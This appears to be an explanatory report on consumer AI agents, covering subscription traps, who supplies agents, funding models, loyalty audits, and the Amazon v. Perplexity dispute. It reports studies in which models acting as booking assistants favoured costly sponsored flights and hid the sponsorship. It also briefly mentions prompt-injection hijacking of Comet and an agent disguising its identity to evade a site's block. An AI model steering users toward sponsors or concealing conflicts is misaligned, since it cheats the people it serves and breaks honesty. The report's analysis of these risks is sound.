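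Some companies earn even more from customers who forget to cancel or find it difficult. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) measured this in *Selling Subscriptions*, using records from a large payment card network. When a card expires, a subscription ends unless the customer enters the new card's details. Cancellations were much higher in the months when cards expired for all ten services they studied, which suggests that many subscribers no longer wanted the service. They estimate that inattention and the effort of cancelling roughly double sellers' revenue from a given group of subscribers. The true effect could be smaller, because some customers may have wanted to continue but did not enter the new details.

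An agent could ask every few months whether anyone still uses a streaming service, and cancel it if the answer is no. The user would not have to remember the subscription or make the effort to cancel it.

Agents can make a pricing tactic unprofitable even if only some customers use them. Suppose 100 customers reach the end of their broadband contracts, and the company makes £15 a month from each. It then raises the price by £10. If 20 customers leave, the company gains £800 a month from those who stay and loses £300 from those who go. If 40 leave, it gains £600 and loses £600, so agents would only have to move 20 more customers to wipe out the profit from the rise. The other 60 would benefit too, unless the company could tell who had an agent and offered only them the lower price.

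Regulators can sometimes stop a tactic directly. Since January 2022, the British regulator has barred home and motor insurers from quoting existing customers more than equivalent new ones. Such a rule protects even people who would never use an agent, but it covers only the tactic and markets the regulator chose.

### Software that already does the work

Before AI agents existed, the British companies Flipper and Look After My Bills automatically moved households to cheaper energy deals, so customers did not have to compare tariffs each year. When wholesale prices rose sharply in 2021, suppliers withdrew their cheap deals, leaving little to switch to. An AI agent would have the same problem in any market where no company makes a good offer.

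The American app Rocket Money cancels subscriptions and negotiates bills for its users. It now has an AI agent, Rowan, which people reach by text message, according to Anthropic's *How Rocket Money built its personal finance agent with Claude*. Anthropic, which supplies the model, reports that Rowan made up almost no facts in its trial. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much users saved.

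Pine, another American company, sells an agent that negotiates phone and internet bills. It claims a 93% success rate, more than 53,000 customers and over $3 million in savings. That is roughly $56 per customer, well below the $180 a year in the example it advertises, although some customers may have wanted help with something other than a bill. In a press release, Pine says that its agent makes phone calls, sends emails and operates software, and that users who cancelled an Xfinity subscription costing over $60 a month saved more than $700 a year. These examples are probably among the best cases rather than typical ones.

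The most convincing evidence comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards them to banks and lenders. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 of these complaints and estimated that using AI raised the chance of a favourable outcome, such as a refund, by 6.9 percentage points. Their statistical method was designed to separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it and those who don't. People who used AI would apparently have done worse than average without it, so simply comparing the two groups would have understated the benefit.

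These people used AI mainly to help them write, but an agent could also collect the evidence, send the complaint and follow up on it. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that AI was already writing or substantially changing at least 17.7% of complaints to the bureau by August 2024. The true share could be higher because heavily edited text is hard to detect.

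Providers can also exaggerate what their agents can do, so a household could need protection from its own agent. DoNotPay, which began by helping drivers contest parking tickets, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered it to pay $193,000, after finding that the company had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer.

### From customer-side tools to agent advocates

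The American writer Doc Searls was an early supporter of software that works for the customer. In 2006 he started ProjectVRM at Harvard. VRM stands for vendor relationship management, the reverse of the customer relationship management software that companies use to track buyers. In *The Intention Economy* (2012), Searls proposed that customers hold their own data, set terms for companies that wanted to use it, and announce what they wanted to buy so that sellers could make offers. These tools never became common, probably in part because customers still had to do much of the work and companies had little reason to accept their terms.

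Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Algorithmic Consumers*, described software that would identify a need, choose a product, negotiate and pay. One of their examples is a washing machine that Samsung and IBM revealed in 2015, which could order and pay for its own detergent. They expected such software to read contract terms that people skip, resist sales tricks aimed at human weaknesses and form groups of buyers to get better prices. But they warned that whoever designed or owned the software could manipulate its choices.

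*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes a representative, who acts for one side, from a go-between, who deals with both. Amazon's website is a go-between, because Amazon earns money from shoppers and sellers and sets the rules under which they meet. A platform agent would put its platform in the same position in everything the agent does for its user. The agent would know the user much better than a website does, and the user would have fewer chances to look elsewhere.

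Kapoor and colleagues suggest running an agent advocate on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user could see what it does and what data it collects. The advocate could block tracking, combine several social media feeds into one, or deal directly with a seller's representative. They see the two kinds of agent as ends of a scale and argue for moving as close to the advocate end as safety allows.

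*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes a personal agent that runs on the user's phone and keeps the calendar, budget and other private information there. If the user needed a new washing machine, the agent would send an online service only the necessary details, such as the maximum width and the delivery date. The service would return several machines with reasons for each, and the agent would check them against the private budget and choose one. The agent would control the final ranking, but it could choose only from the machines the service returned.

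The design also gives power to whoever supplies the software on the phone. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom work for the phone maker Huawei, acknowledge that a supplier who controls the agent could become the next gatekeeper.

### Who is likely to supply the agent

LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes how Shahidi and colleagues compare "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors, with "bring-your-own" agents, which people take from site to site. A bowling-shoe agent needs no setup and works well on its own platform, but it may never mention a competitor's cheaper product. Shahidi says that either kind could become normal, depending on what firms build and what regulators protect.

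Kapoor and colleagues think platform agents are more likely by default. The large platforms already have billions of users and records of how people use their services, which help in training agents. They have also spent heavily on AI and want a return. Newer companies such as OpenAI may not offer an alternative, because some hope to become platforms themselves. Many users may also prefer the convenient option, just as they now prefer the best-known chatbots.

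Some AI assistants already carry advertising. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). Quartz reported that Microsoft's Copilot had included sponsored content from the beginning and that Google was testing advertisements in its AI search. In early 2026 Anthropic said it would not put advertisements in Claude, according to Consumer Reports' *AI News & Marketplace Roundup*.

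Advertisements can appear beside a model's answers without changing them, as OpenAI says its own do, but a company could easily make a model favour its sponsors. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants. The company's instructions suggested prioritising certain airlines, which paid it a commission. When the customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and one that cost little more than half as much.

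Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. All the models sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and when they did, they didn't mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a customer who checked those details still wouldn't learn that the airline had paid for the recommendation.

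These results show how models respond to a hint from their operator, but they don't show that any company gives its agent such a hint. Newer models may also respond differently. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with 12 models and found that a short instruction from the user to compare products eliminated the preference for sponsored ones in all of them. The instruction didn't help with harmful products, such as predatory loans. Few people will know to give it, and a company that wanted to steer them could train its model to ignore it.

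Steering can also be too slight to notice in any one step. If an agent makes five bookings for a holiday and each time picks a partner company that charges £20 more, the holiday costs £100 more.

### How the provider earns its money

The way a provider earns its money affects what it gains from a user's decisions. The table applies common funding models to a household that is renewing its broadband:

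| Funding | The provider earns more when | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The household keeps paying for the agent | It does little work for people who rarely check |
| Share of savings | The bill falls by a large amount | It picks a cheap, unreliable package |
| Commission from sellers | The household switches to a company that pays | It leaves out the best deal, or recommends a pointless switch |
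| Advertising or data | The household sees more offers or reveals more | It prolongs the search and promotes sponsors |
| Public or non-profit money | Funders are satisfied | It improves slowly, or closes when the funding ends |

A provider that charges a subscription for its agent has the least reason to care which broadband company the household chooses. But like the streaming services its agent is supposed to monitor, the provider can profit from customers who forget to cancel. A loyal agent would therefore have to include its own subscription when it reminds its user to cancel.

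Subscriptions also leave most people out. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million paying consumers, so about one user in 18 pays. If good agents are available only to subscribers, the households that most need lower bills may be the least likely to have one.

Ji and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how advertising could change this. A single company sells several plans but doesn't know how much each user values quality. When it improves a cheap plan, some people who would have bought an expensive one switch down. For a user who values quality at θ, the company's gain from each extra unit of quality, before the cost of providing it, is:

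v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)

Here F(θ) is the share of users who value quality at θ or less, and f(θ) is how densely users are clustered around θ. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula simplifies to 2θ − 1, which is negative for the lower half of users. A company that relies on subscriptions alone therefore gives them no useful service. Advertising revenue can make it profitable to serve some of them.

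Advertisements make the middle plans worse, so people with the best plan have less reason to switch down, and the company can charge them more for the same service. In some versions of the model, users as a whole do best when a rule limits advertising without banning it. The result depends on the company having no competitors, and the model treats advertisements as reducing the quality of the service in general. A sponsored recommendation that makes someone overpay by £200 for a washing machine could do more harm than a general drop in quality.

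Advertising could also leave an agent with less information about its user. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said advertisements would make them less willing to use personalisation. Someone who hides their budget from an agent because they don't trust its owner will get a worse choice even if the agent is honest.

Commissions from suppliers let people use an agent for free, but can easily bias it. Suppose the best broadband package costs £33 a month and its supplier pays no commission, while a similar one costs £35 and its supplier pays £60 for each new customer. The agent's provider earns £60 if the agent picks the second package, which costs the household an extra £24 a year. Of the two British switching services, Flipper charged its users an annual fee, while Look After My Bills was free and took commissions from suppliers. If every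 supplier had to pay the same commission, the provider would have no reason to favour one over another, but it would still earn nothing when its agent advised a household to keep its current supplier.

An agent provider that charges a share of the savings earns nothing unless the user's bill falls. Pine takes 20%, so a user who saves $180 pays $36 and keeps $144. This works well for getting a discount on the same package, but less well when the cheaper package is also slower, because the fee depends only on the price.

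A public or non-profit provider has no commercial reason to steer its users. The Australian Energy Regulator runs a free comparison website, Energy Made Easy, that takes no commission, although households still have to do the switching themselves. Consumer Reports is exploring an agent that would put its users' interests first. But an agent costs more to run than a website, because every search and phone call uses computing power. Many people would also hesitate to let a government agency see all their purchases.

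No funding model guarantees that an agent will serve its user's interests, and a provider can change its funding model. A company might start with subscriptions, attract several million users, and then accept commissions once its agent holds so much information about them that leaving is hard. Kapoor and colleagues list this risk among the main objections to their own proposal.

### Two meanings of autonomy

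Supporters say agents give people more autonomy, while critics say they take it away. Both can be right, because autonomy can mean getting results that fit one's aims or making one's own choices. Someone who wants lower bills and more time with their children gets both by handing their broadband contract to an agent, but they make one less decision themselves.

Gal and Elkin-Koren describe the person as one step removed, since the person chooses the agent and the agent chooses the product. Choosing an agent is itself a use of autonomy, but it means little if the person can't tell how the agent decides. Gal and Elkin-Koren expect most people to accept an agent's decisions much as they accept online contracts, without looking at the details.

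Losing the second kind of autonomy often doesn't matter. Few people would miss waiting on hold for 40 minutes to cancel a gym membership, and a company that makes cancelling that hard wasn't respecting their autonomy anyway. The loss matters more when choosing helps to form a person's tastes, as with food or books. *Algorithmic Challenges to Autonomous Choice* (Gal, 2018) describes a conflict between satisfying people's short-term preferences efficiently and preserving their long-term ability to form them. An agent can make this worse by learning from its own purchases. If it orders the same pasta sauce six times and nobody objects, it may mistake the household's indifference for a strong preference.

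Delegating for a long time can also leave people less able to spot an agent's mistakes, as the CMA warns in *Agentic AI and consumers*. There is little direct evidence about shopping, but a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland found something similar among doctors. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes over the same period may explain the drop.

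A household that lets an agent choose its broadband and no longer looks at prices is unlikely to notice if the agent starts to favour a partner company. It will also be badly prepared if the service closes, as customers of the British switching services found.

### Which of a person's wishes should the agent follow?

Even a loyal agent has to decide which instruction to follow when its user's instructions conflict. Suppose someone tells their agent on Sunday not to order any takeaways that week, then asks for a pizza on Thursday night. Refusing would be overbearing, but if the agent always obeyed the latest message, the Sunday instruction would be pointless.

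Michael Schrage, a researcher at MIT, argues that most AI systems act on what the user wants at the moment of typing. His example, described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, is a finance chief who wants to question assumptions before an important announcement but, by midnight, just wants to clear 17 open decisions. An agent told to "clear the queue" would act on the midnight wish and neglect the earlier intention to question assumptions. Schrage proposes a written charter that sets out which interests the agent represents and which decisions it must refer back to the person. The agent would also hold certain decisions, with its reasons, until the person had reviewed them. Schrage has not tested these ideas.

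British gambling companies lower a customer's deposit limit as soon as the customer asks, but make them wait at least 24 hours for an increase. An agent could treat spending limits the same way. A person who still wants the higher limit the next day can have it, so the rule doesn't assume that the earlier wish is always wiser. The delay would be a nuisance in an emergency, such as a broken boiler in January, so the user should be able to choose which limits have one.

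A provider that earns a commission on every takeaway has a good reason to let the user order one on Thursday night, even if the user had earlier planned not to.

### How to check an agent's loyalty

Users can't reliably tell from an AI system's answers whether those answers serve them or the developer's commercial interests, according to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026). Users need information from outside the conversation to judge an agent's loyalty.

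Users first need to know who pays the agent's provider, how much, and for what. A general statement that "we may earn commission" is much less useful than a note beside the recommended package saying that its supplier pays the provider £60 and the runner-up's supplier pays nothing. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that an agent with a duty of loyalty should disclose such a conflict or, if the provider can't remove it, refuse the job. Users also need to know about any instructions the provider has given the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that secret instructions could conflict with the user's own.

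A record of the agent's work would show which packages it compared, which it rejected and why. Software can use such a record to check whether the agent met some of its duties. Liu's negotiation test, *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), checks loyalty, authority, confidentiality, honesty and persistence this way. But it counts an agent as loyal if the agent never accepts terms worse than the user's limit. If that limit was £400, an agent that chose a sponsor's £395 washing machine over an equally good one at £320 would still pass.

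Detecting that kind of bias takes many purchases. Suppose a fair agent would choose a sponsor's product 25% of the time, and a biased one 35%. A tester would need about 160 purchases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical evidence. A household may never buy that many appliances, but an independent laboratory could simulate 160 purchases in an afternoon. It could also switch the sponsor and see whether the recommendations shift to the new sponsor's product. Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to be enough, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that adding advertisements to a chatbot's answers lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

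Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents could carry credentials certifying that they act in their users' interests. A laboratory could issue these after testing, but it would have to retest whenever the provider changed the model, its instructions or its funding. It would also need to buy the service anonymously, because a provider that recognized the laboratory could give it a more loyal agent than ordinary customers get.

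A user who discovers that an agent is biased has to be able to switch to another. An agent that has spent five years learning a family's tastes, sizes and allergies is hard to replace, so the family might keep it even if it is biased. Zhang and colleagues therefore want people to be able to take their agent's memory to another provider. This would also make it easier to check for bias, because the family could give two competing agents the same memory and request and compare their choices.

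## Can firms refuse to deal with a customer's agent?

An agent can switch its user's broadband or buy them a washing machine only if the companies involved will deal with it. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined a request to leave Amazon's shop out of Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers who had sent Muse to the shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking conditions they had agreed to.

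Shops in the United States and the UK can generally choose whom they deal with, provided they don't discriminate on grounds such as race or disability. No general rule requires them to serve a customer's software. But banks in the UK and the EU must give access to certain apps that their customers choose.

### How a website spots an agent

Many websites post instructions for visiting software in a file called robots.txt. By August 2025, Amazon was using its file to tell bots from Meta, Google, Huawei, Mistral and others to stay away, Digiday reported. That November, Amazon added the agent that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information to the list, according to Modern Retail (2025). The file can't block access itself, so it stops only software that follows its instructions.

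To enforce the ban, a site has to recognise the agent. The easiest clue is the user-agent string, a line of text sent with each page request that identifies the browser. If the string identifies the agent, the site can block it with a single rule. If the agent uses an ordinary browser's string instead, the site has to look for other signs, such as an internet address in a data centre or clicks too fast for a person. The site can then refuse the page, set a puzzle or ask for a code from the customer's phone.

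These signs can mislead. An agent that runs in the customer's own browser, on their home connection and in their account, looks much like the customer. Strict rules will also flag some people as agents, such as those whose screen readers move through a page in an unusual way.

### Three ways in

An agent can use a shop's website as a person would, by opening pages and filling in forms. It doesn't need the shop's agreement to do this, but it fails if the shop blocks it or redesigns a page in a way that confuses it. The Information reported that when OpenAI and Google released agents of this kind, many websites treated them as bots and blocked them.

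With an approved connection, the shop's computer sends prices and stock levels to the agent and accepts orders in an agreed format. This is faster and more reliable than clicking through pages, but the shop decides what to send and could leave out a discount or its worst reviews.

The shop can also offer its own agent. In May 2026, Amazon put an assistant called Alexa for Shopping into its search bar by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

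Large retailers had taken different approaches to AI agents by October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The shopping channel QVC let agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns the handbag maker Coach, sold through Google's AI tools but kept agents off its own checkout. Walmart let shoppers pick its products inside Google's Gemini, but its own agent, Sparky, then took over the basket. Amazon blocked outside agents. eBay has also moved to stop independent agents from completing purchases, according to Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents*.

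Amazon's own Buy for Me feature also uses an agent to buy from other retailers' websites for Amazon customers. Some of those retailers told The Information that Amazon had shown out-of-date details of their products. Amazon replied that any retailer can opt out. That is consistent with its complaint about Muse, since Amazon tried to opt out and Meta refused. But an opt-out policy also lets Amazon's agent start buying from a retailer that has never agreed to it.

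### Why shops refuse

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a lawyer's letter to the AI search company Perplexity, Kaba (2025) set out Amazon's objections to Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to the letter, security researchers had shown that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection, and Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for their security. Amazon said it couldn't manage these risks if the agent posed as an ordinary browser. Shops have a similar problem with fraud, because a customer's agent can look like a thief's bot using a stolen password.

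Kaba also argued that Comet made shopping worse because it might miss the best price or delivery option, and because it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way, which can save a journey. The evidence on how agents buy makes the first complaint believable. But most of this harm falls on customers, who chose the agent and can stop using it.

Shops could also lose advertising revenue, a concern fashion retailers raised in Glossy's *As AI shopping agents proliferate, both retailers and consumers have concerns*. Suppose a shop earns £10 on a washing machine and another £5 from advertisements that the buyer sees while browsing. If an agent goes straight to the machine, the shop loses a third of its income from the visit and may raise its prices to compensate. The loss could be smaller, because agents tend to favour products at the top of the page and sellers would still pay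 to be there.

Perplexity thinks Amazon's real motive is advertising, and says Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier (Insurance Journal, 2025). Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers prepare for AI agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be the "front door" of the internet rather than its back end. A shop that only fulfils orders from somebody else's agent can't suggest a second product and has to compete again for each sale.

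People have always sent friends, relatives and assistants to shop for them, and shops rarely ask who the goods are for. Perplexity compares its Comet assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at the checkout. Amazon compares outside agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon's comparison fits Buy with Pro, an earlier Perplexity service, better than it fits Comet. Buy with Pro ordered through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult for customers. With Comet, customers use their own accounts, so Amazon knows who is buying and can deal with them directly.

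### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop the Buy with Pro orders and to keep agents out of Amazon's shop until the two companies had agreed terms, according to Kaba. It released Comet the following year. In August 2025, Amazon noticed that Comet was presenting itself as Google Chrome and asked Perplexity to identify the agent, but Perplexity refused. Amazon blocked the agent on 19 August, and Perplexity released a version that evaded the block within 24 hours, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the user-agent string to get round the block.

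Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it, and that this had caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

On 9 March 2026, a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Comet's agent from customers' Amazon accounts until the court decided the case. The judge had indicated that the decision was close. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge granted the order because Amazon had not given permission, regardless of what customers had allowed. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, and threw it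 out on 4 August.

In his opinion for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith describes how the Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is a tool. The court concluded that the customer accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and that Perplexity probably didn't access them.

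Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for acting as Perplexity's accomplices. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert raised involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

The ruling is narrow and doesn't decide whether a company could control its agent so closely that the company itself would be accessing the site, or whether Amazon could win under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that AI companies can still face claims over contracts, negligence or other wrongs, and intellectual property.

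Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. Constantin reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling relied on a description of what those servers do.

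### The customer's permission and the site's permission

An agent needs its user's permission to act for them. A signed mandate can prove that the agent has this permission, but it doesn't settle whether a website has to accept the agent. The district judge held that the customer's permission couldn't replace Amazon's. The appeals court didn't decide that question because it found that Perplexity hadn't entered Amazon's computers.

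The August ruling also doesn't give agents a right to access a site. Amazon can keep trying to block Comet, and Smith points out that it can still regulate access through its terms of service. A customer can give an agent their password but can't exempt it from terms they have accepted. If those terms ban agents, a customer who uses one may be breaking a contract, and the shop might close their account. A ruling that protects the agent's provider from hacking law could therefore leave more of the risk with its users.

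### What banks have to allow

Budgeting apps had a similar dispute with banks. Many asked customers for their online banking passwords and logged in as them, a method called screen scraping, and some banks tried to block it. From January 2018, new European payment rules, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, gave customers a right to use such apps. The CMA also ordered Britain's nine largest current account providers to build a common connection for the apps, a system known as open banking.

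To read a customer's bank account or start a payment from it, an app needs approval from a financial regulator and the customer's explicit consent, and it must identify itself to the bank. The bank must then give the app access, even if the two have no contract. The bank can refuse if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorised access, but it must report the refusal to the regulator.

The system grew slowly, reaching about 15 million British users by mid-2025. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a similar rule in October 2024, but banks sued, and the bureau decided to revise it. A right of access is also less useful if the bank can set the price, and in 2025 JPMorgan Chase agreed a deal under which Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, pays the bank for its customers' data.

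### What a right to send an agent would need

| | Open banking in the UK and EU | A possible version for retail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A regulator approves the app, which identifies itself to the bank | A public register of agent providers, and signed proof of whom the agent acts for |
| Data | Account details and transactions | Orders, contracts and warranties, as well as current prices and stock |
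| Actions | Starting a payment | Buying, returning, cancelling and complaining |
| Grounds for refusal | Evidence of fraud or unauthorised access | The same, plus too many visits or purchases |

The case for giving agents a right of access is weaker for a shop's products than for a customer's own records. A bank holds the customer's money, while a shop owns its stock and usually decides how to sell it. The case is therefore strongest where the customer already has a relationship with the company. For example, someone who can cancel a broadband contract on the company's website could reasonably ask for the right to have an agent cancel it there. A law might start with tasks like these and leave shopping among unfamiliar sellers until later.

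The EU already has part of such a system for data. Its Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give customers, and anyone they authorise, free and continuous access to the data those customers generate there. An authorised agent could use this data to learn that a household buys printer ink every two months, but the data rule doesn't require Amazon to accept the agent's order for more.

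The CMA argues in *Agentic AI and consumers* that agents are limited by the information they can reach, and that companies still hold people's data in separate places and formats. It calls data portability "a structural condition for dynamic markets". If people can't give a new agent their data and preferences, or if it can't work across companies' services, they may be stuck with their current one. The CMA wants common standards for permissions and logs, and reliable ways to prove an agent's identity and authority. It suggests using the UK's digital identity scheme for that proof. It doesn't propose requiring shops to accept agents, and it warns against sweeping regulation of AI.

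Agents would need limits too. An agent that checks a price every hour will rarely miss a bargain, and it makes 24 requests a day instead of the 86,400 it would make by checking every second. Shops could also cap how many scarce goods, such as concert tickets, each customer can buy, so that nobody gets more by running ten agents. A small shop might struggle to build the connection, so the duty could apply only to the largest sites, as the CMA's order applied only to the largest banks.

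A law requiring agents to identify themselves would also have to give them a right to access shops. Otherwise, shops could admit agents that promote their products and exclude those that compare prices. Smith considers Perplexity's decision not to identify its agent central to the dispute, and an identifying string would have let Amazon block it.

### Who gets approved

Approved connections can favour platform agents even if no shop intends it. If negotiating terms with one retailer takes 20 hours, reaching 500 retailers would take 10,000 hours, more than five years of one person's work. Google can easily staff that work, and retailers want to reach its users. A small non-profit with an agent advocate probably can't, and many retailers may not answer its emails. A common technical standard would reduce the work of building each connection, but the non-profit would still need each retailer's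 consent.

The terms can also weaken the customer's agent. When Walmart's Sparky takes over a basket from Gemini, it handles the last steps of the purchase and could suggest a more expensive model or an extended warranty. An agent advocate that accepted the same terms would have to leave its user to deal with the shop's agent alone during those steps.

Platforms that run both a shop and an agent have a further advantage. In March 2026, Amazon began to accept product feeds from other merchants for Shop Direct, which shows customers goods that Amazon doesn't sell, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Amazon's assistant can therefore draw on both Amazon's catalogue and other shops' catalogues, while an outside agent can't search Amazon's. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website,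 so an agent that can't check prices there will often miss the offer its user would have chosen.

In *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*, EMARKETER expects that Amazon will eventually have to open up to AI agents as more people start their shopping with AI. Amazon might do so through deals with a few large AI companies, which would still shut out independent agents.

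## What happens when everyone has an agent?

If every shop, landlord and employer accepted agents, and everyone had a good one, the average person would probably gain less than the first few users did, because some of what an agent wins for its user comes from somebody else. An agent that reaches a landlord first takes the flat from another tenant, and one that gets £20 off a bicycle costs the seller £20. Other gains leave nobody worse off, such as finding a buyer for a bicycle that would have rusted in a shed.

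Competition between agents can make both sides poorer. Suppose a buyer's agent can spend £1 on extra computing to push a price down by £2, and the seller's agent can spend £1 to push it up by £2. Each side is £1 better off if it spends, whatever the other does. But if both spend, the price stays where it was and each has lost £1.

### A hundred tenants and twenty flats

The effort of writing messages used to limit how many people sent. Suppose 100 tenants want 20 flats, and each has time to write to five landlords. Each landlord gets about 25 messages and offers the flat to one sender at random, so a tenant has roughly an 18% chance of at least one offer. If one tenant gets an agent that writes to all 20 landlords, that tenant's chance rises to about 55%. Once all 100 tenants have one, each landlord gets 100 messages and everyone's chance is back to 18%. The agents save tenants some writing,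 but at five minutes a message, each landlord now spends more than eight hours reading instead of about two.

Few landlords would spend eight hours reading messages. They might stop after the first 30, which favours the fastest agents, or ask every tenant for a video, which brings back the effort that the agents had removed.

Something similar has happened in hiring. American recruiters handle about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby cited in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). A weak job market also makes people apply for more jobs, so AI may explain only part of the rise. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025) describes a remote technology job that drew 400 applications in 12 hours and more than 1,200 within days. The recruiter took the advert down and was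 still narrowing the list three months later.

Job seekers can pay about $20 for a tool that applies to every job on the hiring platform Greenhouse, according to its chief executive in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad* (Royle, 2026). In response, Greenhouse lets applicants mark one job a month as their "dream job", and those who do get hired at about five times the usual rate. People probably save the mark for jobs that suit them, so the mark may explain only part of the difference. Greenhouse has also bought a company whose AI can interview every applicant. If each interview takes half an hour, applying for 1,000 jobs takes 500 hours, at least until applicants send agents to the interviews too. But Axios reports that 38% of American candidates say they have abandoned an application because it included an AI interview, so these interviews also put off people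 the employer might have wanted.

A fee would work in a similar way. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to start charging for actions that agents make almost free, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge visiting software. At 20p a message, writing to five landlords would cost £1 and writing to 1,000 would cost £200. Unlike giving everybody the same number of dream jobs, a fee is hardest on people with little money.

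### What a good letter used to show

When cover letters become easy to write, employers learn less from them. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, gave some of its members a tool that wrote cover letters tailored to each job. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million applications from before and after the change. Access to the tool seemed to raise a worker's chance of hearing back by 5.2%, although that estimate was not robust. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52%. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started. Cui and colleagues found no change in the total amount of hiring.

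*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates what would happen on the same website if letters revealed nothing about ability. Before AI, a clearly better-tailored letter helped a worker as much as cutting their bid by $26. Capable workers found such letters easier to write, so a good one was evidence of ability. In the simulation without this evidence, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, so the main effect was to move work from more able workers to less able ones.

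### How sellers can respond

Sellers who lose money to better-informed customers can make their prices harder to compare. The economists Glenn and Sara Ellison found shops doing this on an early price comparison website. The shops advertised a very cheap, low-quality memory chip, then persuaded many customers to buy a better one. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to respond to agents with more sophisticated versions of these tactics.

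Adding more tariffs won't by itself stop an agent from comparing prices. If a broadband company offers four speeds, three contract lengths, five television packages and four introductory discounts, an agent can work out all 240 prices in seconds. A price is harder to work out when it depends on information the agent doesn't have, such as how much the household will use its phone abroad next year. A company could also stop publishing prices and give a quote only after asking about the customer, which would let it charge more to people who seem able to pay.

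Sellers can use agents too. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a tenant's agent never gets impatient, so it could start bargaining 18 months before a summer rental and talk to many landlords at once. A landlord's agent could do the same with many tenants. Neither side would then gain much from having a patient agent, though both might still find a better match.

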